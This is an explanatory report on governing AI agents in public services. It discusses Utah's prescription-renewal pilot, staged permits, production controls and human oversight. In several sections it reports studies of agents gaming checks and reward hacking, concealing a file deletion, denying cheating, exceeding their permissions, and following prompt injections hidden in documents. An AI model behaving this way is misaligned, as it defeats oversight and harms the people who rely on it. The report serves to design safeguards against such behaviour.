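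Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in phase 1. Neither article gives the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether Utah was dissatisfied with the results or the company had not yet reached 250 patients. *Fierce Healthcare* also reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase 2, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000. Finding no serious errors in 1,000 cases would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of serious errors, compared with 3% for a sample of 100.

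Even perfect results in both phases would leave considerable uncertainty about the error rate. After 1,250 clean cases, its upper bound is 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. In phase 3, a 5% sample would catch an error that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals only about once in every 20,000 renewals. Complaints and pharmacists might reveal a dangerous mistake sooner. The agreement allows pharmacists and patients to request a physician's review, and requires the company to report any harm it learns of.

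About three months after launch, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated disagreements between its agent and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state considered them unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

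Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board wanted the pilot suspended. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the current phase, but it didn't address what evidence would justify the next one. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

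The American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself establish safety. This is sound, because a physician who sees only what the agent has gathered may miss the same problem as the agent. The College opposed moving to the next phase, autonomous renewals, until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that hurried physicians may approve whatever the agent recommends, and wanted records of how often they override it.

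A particular weakness was that Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews. The state has begun an independent review. An outside physician who interviewed a sample of patients without seeing the agent's notes would provide better evidence than a second company physician reading the same file.

Doctronic's founders replied that the existing system is the greater danger. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they cite 125,000 American deaths a year among people who don't take their medicines as prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also makes a comparison with existing practice. It considers whether the agent needs patients' existing health records, given what information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions.

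The founders are right that delay also does harm, and requiring perfection before the next stage could keep a useful service from patients. But one of them, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that figure includes patients who can't afford the medicine. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, and the pilot had not yet measured whether they prevented any.

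The agent may also change between phases. Pavelle's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told *Fierce Healthcare* that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That might help patients, but the 250 earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello similarly warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes major changes after approval with less scrutiny than at the start.

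The state has meanwhile approved agents with more authority. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system may write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. Utah was right to start Nolla at its own first stage, because Doctronic's record with renewals is little evidence of how well another company's agent will choose a new treatment. Utah also brought in outside evaluators for its new pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

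### California's separate permits for driverless cars

California separates the stages more formally. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, another for testing it without a driver, and a third for deploying it to the public. A company has to apply for each, so completing a certain number of trips isn't enough by itself to reduce human supervision.

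Separate permits also make it easier to return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023, after a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver. Utah can also modify or cancel its agreements, but California's permits make it clear which stage a company would return to. The permit city could do the same by issuing separate authorisations for the silent run, the limited live pilot and production, each with an expiry date.

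### Pressure to advance

The people who know most about a pilot are often those who most want it to succeed. The Australian Government's *Scenario 2* describes an agency that tested AI for sorting incoming correspondence. Before development began, the agency set targets for processing time, accuracy and staff workload. The system exceeded its performance benchmarks, and the sponsor quickly approved a pilot. It later reached production after meeting the sponsor's expectations for results, risk controls and governance.

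The agency was right to set its criteria early. But the scenario, which the government presents as a success, mentions no independent reviewer. A sponsor who has promised savings to a minister has a strong reason to interpret a borderline result favorably. The Forum's separate risk owner partly solves this, as long as they don't report to the sponsor. In the permit city, the head of permits could present the evidence and answer questions, and an official from another department could decide whether the agent moves to the next stage.

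Money already spent also creates pressure to continue. Suppose the city has spent $300,000 on its agent and needs another $100,000 to finish it, but after disappointing tests it expects savings of only $60,000. Finishing would lose a further $40,000. The $300,000 is gone either way, so it should not affect the decision, though the official who approved it may find that hard to accept. Smaller contracts that let the city stop at each gate would reduce the amount at stake.

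Deadlines can have the same effect. Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months from signature, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, yet the company was still in phase 1 seven months into the partnership. A fixed term prevents an endless pilot, but it also tempts everyone to shorten the later phases. If the deadline arrives before there is enough evidence to move on, the safest default is to keep the agent in its current phase or withdraw its authorisation.

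A team under pressure may also repeat the test until the agent passes. Suppose the city would accept a single month of 1,000 applications without a serious error. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing in any month. If the team can try for six months and submit the best one, the chance of passing rises to 94%, even though the agent hasn't improved. The city should therefore count every case since the last change to the agent, including those from the months it failed.

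## What controls does an agent in production need?

Once the permit agent is in production, it writes to real applicants, and officers no longer read all its work before it takes effect. Some mistakes will get through, so the city needs controls that keep them small until somebody notices, and a way to correct them afterwards.

### Which controls are mandatory?

The Australian Government's June 2026 addendum on agents covers most of these controls. It separates criteria that agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet.

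| Control | Wording | What it means for the permit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and limited access | Must | It has its own account, which opens only the systems it needs |
| Fail-safes and a kill switch | Must | Staff can stop it and restore the records it changed |
| Human accountability | Must | The head of permits answers for its letters |
| Continuous monitoring | Must | The city watches its actions, tools and memory while it runs |
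| Secure retirement | Must | The city closes its account and deals with its data |
| Approvals that agents cannot bypass | Should | It cannot send a letter that still needs an officer's approval |
| Rules for memory | Should | The city decides what it may remember, and for how long |
| A "control tower" | Should | One dashboard covers all the city's agents |

The addendum doesn't specify whether agencies have to adopt the underlying standard, so a "must" is best read as a condition for meeting the standard. Some of the mandatory criteria are also loose. For example, agencies must monitor agents continuously, but this only "may include" checking for goal drift, a gradual departure from the agent's set goals. Nothing in the Digital NSW guide is mandatory, although agencies still have to follow the laws and policies it lists.

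It is odd to recommend, rather than require, approvals that an agent can't bypass. Without them, a rule that an officer must approve every letter works only if the agent follows it.

### Access and limits outside the model

Suppose the city divides the permit work among six agents that share one account. If an applicant gets a wrong letter, the log can't show which agent sent it, and the city can't cut off one agent without cutting off the other five. Separate accounts solve both problems. They also let the city give each agent only the access it needs, so the scheduling agent can change the inspection calendar but can't open floor plans.

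The Australian Government also requires agencies to prevent agents from giving themselves more access. The World Economic Forum wants access to be time-limited as well. The city could issue the document agent a key that opens one application and expires when the agent has finished processing that application. A malicious instruction hidden in a site plan might then make the agent leak that application, but not the other 999 that month.

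The city should enforce these limits outside the model. The Forum recommends separating the part of the system that reasons from the part that executes. In the permit system, the agent would only propose an action, such as sending a letter to an applicant. An ordinary program would then check that the agent has permission, that the address matches the file and that any necessary approval is on record. The program would apply fixed rules, so nobody could persuade it to make an exception. Only this program would have the password for the mail server.

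Written instructions are a much weaker control. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cyber security tasks with three versions of the instructions. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and four models cheated more when the wording was stricter. Hacking tasks invite cheating more than permit work does. Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent many violations and take almost no effort.

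An outside program can check that a letter goes to the right person, but not whether that person needs a topographic survey. Somebody has to examine the agent's judgement separately, which requires a reliable record.

### Logs the agent cannot edit

The program that executes an agent's actions should also write the log, and no agent should have permission to change or delete entries. The city can store the log on a separate system and add to each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If anyone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next entry, and an auditor can detect the change.

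Production controls cannot rely solely on an agent's own account of its work. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cyber tests by AISI in which GPT-5.4, for example, cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, most would not admit to doing anything wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no case in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* where an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. However, an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on such a list, so the finding doesn't remove the need for protected logs.

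The World Economic Forum wants organisations to be able to reconstruct every consequential action, including the information and tools the agent used, who approved the action and what happened next. If someone disputes a letter, the city would need the version of the application that the agent read, because the applicant may have since replaced a drawing. The Australian Government also wants agencies to record the agent's reasoning. Agencies can keep a separate record of the decision that is safe to share, because the reasoning may contain personal details.

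### How often should the city check?

If a fault made an agent issue 200 wrong decisions an hour, day and night, the agent could make 33,600 (200 × 168) before a weekly audit. An hourly check that caught the fault the first time would limit the number to 200.

A check that relies on a small sample may not catch errors quickly. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions an hour and 200 of them (2%) are wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 random decisions every hour has about a 33% chance of seeing a wrong one in each sample. It would take three hours on average to find one, by which time the agent would have made 600 wrong decisions. Automatic checks of every action are faster, but they catch only faults that a program can recognise, such as a letter to the wrong address.

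The permit agent is much slower. At the illustrative rate of 20 wrong letters a month, or about five a week, an hourly check would usually find none. But a software fault could make the agent write to everyone in the database at once. The city should therefore decide how often to check based on how fast the agent could do harm, which may be much faster than its normal pace.

A cap on letters makes that worst case manageable. The agent handles about six applications per working hour, so the city could block it from sending more than ten letters an hour. With hourly checks, a runaway agent would send at most ten wrong letters between checks. The cap helps less over a weekend, when nobody checks, so the city should also switch the agent off outside office hours unless somebody is on call.

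### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Some controls should stop the agent automatically. The World Economic Forum suggests caps on spending and on the number of actions, which would halt an agent stuck in a loop. The city could add its own triggers, such as three attempts in a day to open a forbidden file.

To shut down an agent, staff need to switch off the model, freeze the outgoing mail queue, revoke the agent's access keys and list the cases it left half-finished, such as an inspection it cancelled without booking a new one. If the agent has already placed 40 letters in the queue, the mail server will send them even after the model is off, unless staff freeze the queue.

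Rollback can mean returning to an earlier version of the agent or reversing what the agent did. The first is possible only if the supplier still offers the old model, so the city should require continued access to it in the contract. To reverse the agent's actions, the city should use the log to restore only the records that the agent changed. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would also erase the work officers have done today.

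Some actions are difficult or impossible to reverse. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported online. An AI classifier labelled 17.2% as destructive actions. It judged that 17.1% took real effort to recover from and that another 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about failures than routine use, so the figures don't measure how often agents do damage. They suggest that a city should plan for damage that a rollback won't repair. For the permit agent, the city would need a budget for refunding unnecessary surveys, in addition to the correction letter from the live pilot.

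While the agent is off, people have to do its work. Digital NSW advises agencies to test manual takeover and rollback in conditions close to production. Officers would need about 250 hours a month (an illustrative figure) to do all the permit agent's work, which is equivalent to between one and two full-time posts. If the city abolished those posts after launch, officials would be reluctant to use the shutdown switch, even though it would still work. To check whether officers still have the time and skills, the city could switch the agent off for one day every three months and have them process that day's applications.

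### Owners, the register and retirement

An agency can't supervise agents it doesn't know about. The World Economic Forum notes that employees can now build agents themselves, and that useful ones may spread from team to team without formal approval. It recommends bringing agents into the formal process once they connect to the organisation's systems, work across teams or take consequential actions. Digital NSW's checklist includes an asset register, in which a useful entry for a permit agent would list the owner, model version, permissions, review date and the phone number of someone who can stop the agent.

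Digital NSW limits each owner to three to five agents by default, though agencies can approve exemptions. Under that limit, a council with 40 agents would need between 8 and 14 owners. The limit is a sensible safeguard against giving one manager all 40, but the number of agents is a crude measure of work. Five agents that tidy archives may need less attention than one that drafts refusals. The limit also discourages dividing a job among several narrow agents, which is otherwise a good way to restrict each agent's access. The city's six permit agents, for example, would exceed one owner's quota. Digital NSW partly addresses this by recommending a separate system owner for work that involves several agents.

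Agencies also need to plan an agent's retirement. If the city replaces the scheduling agent but leaves its account open, an attacker who finds the old password can still change the calendar, with no owner monitoring it. The Australian Government requires agencies to shut down a retired agent's processes, deal with its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. But an agency that deleted the logs immediately could no longer answer an appeal about last month's letter. The city should close the accounts on the final day and keep the logs until both the appeal period and the legal retention period have ended. The World Economic Forum adds that somebody must take over the agent's tasks, since applicants will still be waiting for their inspections.

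### When several agents work together

Two agents that work correctly can still conflict. The scheduling agent may try to book an inspection while the zoning agent tries to put the application on hold. The city could give the hold priority until an officer decides. Agents can also wait for each other indefinitely, so after a set time the case should go to a person.

Such rules are harder to agree on across organisations. If an architect's agent negotiates an inspection date with the city's agent, each agent follows its own organisation's rules. The Forum offers no universal way to settle conflicts between those rules, but it recommends verifiable identities, records that others can audit and a clearly accountable person on each side.

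Agents also pass work to each other, which can accidentally widen their access. Suppose the document agent can read only the current application, whereas the records agent can read the whole archive. A hidden instruction in a site plan tells the document agent to fetch the neighbour's file. The document agent can't open the file itself, but it could ask the records agent for it. Under the Forum's rule, an agent working for another may use only the permissions that both of them have. The records agent would have to refuse, because the document agent doesn't have permission to read that file.

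Under this rule, an agent that coordinates five specialists needs every permission they use on its behalf, which could make it the most dangerous agent in the system. The city can limit the danger by defining permissions narrowly. For example, the coordinator might have permission to book an inspection for the application it is handling, while only the scheduling agent can access the calendar directly.

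Limited permissions don't prevent agents from copying each other's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully to pass an automated check, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. So if one permit agent learns to close difficult cases by marking them as duplicates, the city should correct those cases and also remove them from any memory the agents share.

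### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

A team of agents can also neglect a problem that a single agent would have fixed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to one agent and to a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers). The job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted by design. Catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

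The teams' software generally missed more patients than the single agent's. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower. With two less capable models, the gap was one to five points. But on a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A city therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another job.

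Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software, so they discovered its failures less often. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they did discover. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

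Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, though one model's team remained eight points behind on the news task.

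The study covers only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work at the company. Programming also differs from permit work. But it is easy to imagine the city's zoning agent detecting a wrong address on an application and continuing because addresses are the document agent's job.

The remedy conflicts with least access because it would let the safety lead change everything. The city could instead let one agent read the whole case and stop it, but not change anything. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with these limits, so the city would have to try it in a silent run first.

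### Why approval expires

An approval applies to the agent that the city tested, but that agent may soon change. The most obvious change is a new model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so even switching between models from the same developer can make a large difference.

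Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The permit agent might similarly clear a backlog by closing applications that it should have processed.

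The rates are a good reason not to let a supplier replace the model without the city's consent, because a replacement could give better answers in most cases and still be more likely to break rules. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, so a permit agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would not necessarily cheat in 628 of 1,000 applications.

Memory can change an agent's behavior even if nobody updates the agent. Suppose an officer tells the permit agent that one basement project on a steep site doesn't need a survey, and the agent remembers this as a rule for all steep sites. Its decisions change, even though its model and permissions are the same as when it was approved. Vaid found that 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The city should therefore test the agent with the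 memory it has built up in live use and keep a clean copy of the memory to return to.

New tools and new uses are easier to notice. The World Economic Forum recommends recording every connection to an outside tool, with its scope and the conditions for cutting it off, and specifying in advance which changes would take the agent beyond its approved use. For example, an agent approved to check home extensions might work equally well on restaurants, but that would be a new use because its tests didn't cover features such as kitchen vents.

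The triggers in the next table draw mainly on the Forum's list. The responses are suggestions for the invented city.

| Trigger for re-authorisation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The supplier replaces the model | Sandbox tests, then a new silent run |
| New tool or permission | The agent gains access to payments | New impact rating and approval before use |
| New use, users or jurisdiction | The agent starts checking restaurants | Separate authorisation |
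| Change to instructions or memory | Officers let it remember past cases | Repeat the standard tests with the live memory |
| Change in rules or data | The council amends the zoning code | Retest the affected kinds of application |
| Incident or near miss | A letter wrongly orders a demolition | Stop, find the cause, then obtain a fresh approval |
| Drift | Corrections by officers double in a month | Experts review a sample and decide whether to stop |
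| Review date | Six months have passed | Approval ends unless the risk owner renews it |

The last trigger is easy to ignore when everyone is busy. The city can set the agent's keys to expire on the review date, so the agent stops unless somebody renews them. This is safe only if officers can take over the agent's work.

If every small change required a full review, staff might delay a security fix or describe a major change as a minor one. The city can automatically run a standard set of tests after every change and seek new approval if the results get worse or the change is on the list. The Forum adds that a person should review every update before it takes effect.

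### Does continuous monitoring solve the problem?

Re-authorisation still depends on somebody noticing an event and reporting it to the right office. Schmitz and colleagues doubt that public bodies can do this fast enough. They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Data protection, cyber security and accessibility each belonged to a separate unit or person, often with power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units or people at particular moments, such as when a project started using new data or moved to a new stage. After approval, the officials generally did not treat governance as a continuing task.

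Some officials described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial. Teams reduced the scope of a project before showing it to the compliance units, a practice some called "self-censorship". This might remove a risky feature, but it could also prevent the compliance units from discussing it. Projects went better where compliance experts joined the steering team.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement will cope poorly with agents because agents produce so many events. Consulting a separate unit about every unusual action would be too expensive for the permit office. The researchers propose moving much of the oversight into the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination.

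The argument is convincing, but the evidence is limited. The officials had all taken a course that the first author coordinated, and they described how their agencies governed digital projects in general. The study therefore documents a structure that looks unsuitable for agents, but doesn't measure how often that structure has failed to control one.

Continuous monitoring solves the timing problem, at least for faults that it can detect. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Even a perfect alarm is of little use if the person on duty lacks the authority to act on it. Suppose the system warns that the permit agent is opening unrelated files, but the duty officer needs the data protection unit's consent to stop it. If the unit takes days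 to answer, the agent can keep opening files in the meantime.

The city should therefore authorize the duty officer to stop the agent immediately, without having to justify the decision first. Restarting it should require the risk owner's approval, because a mistaken restart could repeat the harm, while a mistaken stop delays some applications for a few hours.

Moving oversight into departments also risks leaving it undone if no one person is responsible for it. Schmitz and colleagues also found that many employees outside digital units were already overworked and had few digital skills. The city would have to name one person for each shift and give them time for the job. Even then, that person might not be able to supervise an agent effectively.

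### Notice, explanation and appeal

Monitoring will miss some mistakes that are obvious to the applicant, who knows, for instance, that the basement already exists. This gives the city a practical reason, whatever notice the law requires, to tell applicants when they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person. Digital NSW recommends disclosing the agent's role and the use of people's data, and including a right of reply among the production controls.

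The letter also needs an explanation that the applicant can check. The Australian Government requires agencies to explain how their agents reach decisions, and suggests having the model write out its reasoning step by step. That record may help an investigator, but a model can write a plausible justification that leaves out the real reason, so the city should base its explanation on the log and the building code. A useful letter would name the drawing that shows a steep slope, cite the rule that requires a survey, and mention that work inside an existing basement may be exempt.

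An appeal should go to an officer with power to change the result. An incomplete application expires after 30 days, so if the officer takes 20 of those days to decide, an applicant who loses the appeal has only 10 left to get a survey. The city should therefore pause the deadline and block the agent from sending reminders while it considers the appeal.

A successful appeal may reveal a fault that affects many other people. Suppose the agent sends 20 wrong letters in a month and five recipients complain. If the city corrects only those five cases, the other 15 applicants may pay for surveys they don't need. Staff should search the log for letters with the same fault, correct them all and refund anyone who has already paid.

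The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Appeals may be rare because the agent is accurate, or because people can't understand the letter or fear annoying the office that decides their permit. The city could phone a random sample of applicants who didn't appeal, with an interpreter if needed, and ask what they thought the letter required them to do.

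## Can people still supervise an agent that handles most cases?

A duty officer can have a working shutdown switch and still not notice that anything is wrong. Automatic checks can't judge whether a steep site needs a survey, so the city relies on people to catch that kind of mistake.

### Three oversight modes

DTA describes three modes of oversight in the background to its addendum on agents. The modes differ in when a person gets involved. The last column shows how the invented city could use each one.

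| Mode | When a person acts | What DTA suggests it for | Permit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Before the action takes effect | Payments, entitlements, mass notifications | Refunds, letters to a whole district |
| Human-on-the-loop | While the agent works | Live supervision, with power to pause or override | Routing applications, booking inspections |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Afterwards | Periodic audits, samples of completed actions | Filing documents |

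Under DTA's criteria, agencies must use one of the first two modes, so a later audit is not enough by itself, even for an agent that only files documents. The city can still add audits to either mode. But an agency can easily meet the requirement on paper, because someone with a dashboard and a pause button counts as "on the loop" whether or not they would notice a mistake.

### How much can people check?

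Approving actions beforehand is practical for a few refunds a week, but not for every case in a large service. Suppose, for illustration, that a national agency has an agent that decides 10,000 benefit claims a day. A person needs five minutes to check each claim, and 0.5% of the decisions, or 50 a day, are wrong.

| Claims checked | Hours a day | Reviewers working seven hours | Wrong decisions among them |
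|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 833 | 119 | 50 |
| 10% sample | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| 2% sample | 17 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The agency can probably review the 2% sample, but on an average day 49 of the 50 errors never reach a reviewer. The sample contains no errors on about 36% of days (0.98 to the power of 50).

A sample is more useful for measuring the error rate. Over 20 working days, reviewers would check 4,000 claims and find about 20 errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%. This assumes that they notice every error. If they miss half, the agency will believe the rate is about 0.25% when it is actually about 0.5%.

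Live supervision doesn't solve the problem of volume. If the agent decides all its claims within the same seven hours, it finishes one every two and a half seconds. Nobody can read that fast, so the supervisor has to watch totals and alarms, which might reveal a sudden jump in refusals but not 50 ordinary-looking errors.

An agency also can't use accuracy alone to work out how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the invented agency, that 9.6-point difference in review rates would mean 960 more claims to review every day, or 80 hours of work.

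### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers also miss some of the errors in front of them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Another is the loss of vigilance over time. Researchers first observed this in radar operators during the Second World War, according to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. The operators got worse at detecting targets within a 30-minute session.

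Rare errors are easier to miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. At the invented agency, only 0.5% of decisions are wrong.

Data on coding agents suggest that people can quickly get into the habit of approving an agent's requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users approve carelessly. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

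Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so real users might be more careful. But even if real users rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

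Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, an option some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 cases, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

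Plain language doesn't prevent bad approvals either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive ones. A group that first wrote standing rules for the assistant did worse. They mostly chose the rule "ask", then approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about.

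Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) ran an experiment closer to government work. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Most of the caseworkers saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%. On the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. Seeing a wrong suggestion reduced this by 18 percentage points. The effect was worst on the easier questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds.

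The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was nearly zero (0.04). Its suggestions still raised the caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But even with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, they reached only 76% because they rejected many correct suggestions.

People may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Automation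 bias is therefore not universal, but reviewers who overturn correct decisions also harm applicants.

People may be most likely to defer to an AI system when its decision is too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. Teachers corrected overly generous grades at similar rates in both groups, but were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. If permit officers react the same way, the errors they miss will include wrongful refusals, which are among the most harmful.

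### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

A weak reviewer can be worse than none if the agency relies on the review to justify using the agent. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument after examining 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

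The requirement then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have to improve or abandon, and blame frontline staff when something goes wrong. Green's example is the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit after a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers mainly responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

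Green also points out that agencies contradict themselves when they adopt algorithms because they expect them to make better predictions than staff, then ask the same staff to correct the algorithms. The argument is still relevant to current policy because human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

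One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes this view and tries to identify the conditions under which oversight works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how child-welfare staff responded to wrong risk scores, and Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of them.

The type of task may also matter. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't check when making the decision. Oversight should work better when the reviewer can check the answer, as a permit officer can by opening the file to see whether the drainage plan is there. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they could read it.

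Green would still let people take part in decisions, but agencies would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned oversight works. They could adopt the system only after public review and approval. The evidence requirement is the most useful part for phased governance because a stage gate can include it. For instance, the invented city's grid relied on officers to check drafted refusals, but the city didn't test whether they did until it began tracking how often they rejected the drafts.

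### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions with an algorithm's help if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This is some of the better evidence for any remedy, but the method takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole job. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 20 minutes, reviewing the invented agency's 2% sample would take 67 hours a day instead of 17. The agency could therefore reserve this method for a smaller sample and for the most serious cases.

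Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their radiology experiment that it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person with AI assistance, unless people learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly. The agency could send unusual claims to officers without a recommendation and leave simple ones to the agent. This would work only if the agency could reliably tell which claims were unusual.

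Choosing which decisions to review by their consequences, for example by sending every refusal to a person, guarantees that somebody at least looks at the decisions that could do most harm. If 300 of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions were refusals, reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each one, three times as long as before, and need only 75 hours a day in total. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a similar argument from Microsoft, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

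There is less evidence that people review more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests people pay more attention to larger decisions, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In Yan's experiment, a third group decided on only 10 of the 18 actions because a model allowed the rest. They blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% among people who reviewed everything, so fewer requests didn't make them noticeably more careful. The agency should also keep its random sample, because reviewers who see only refusals will never find a claim that the agent wrongly approved.

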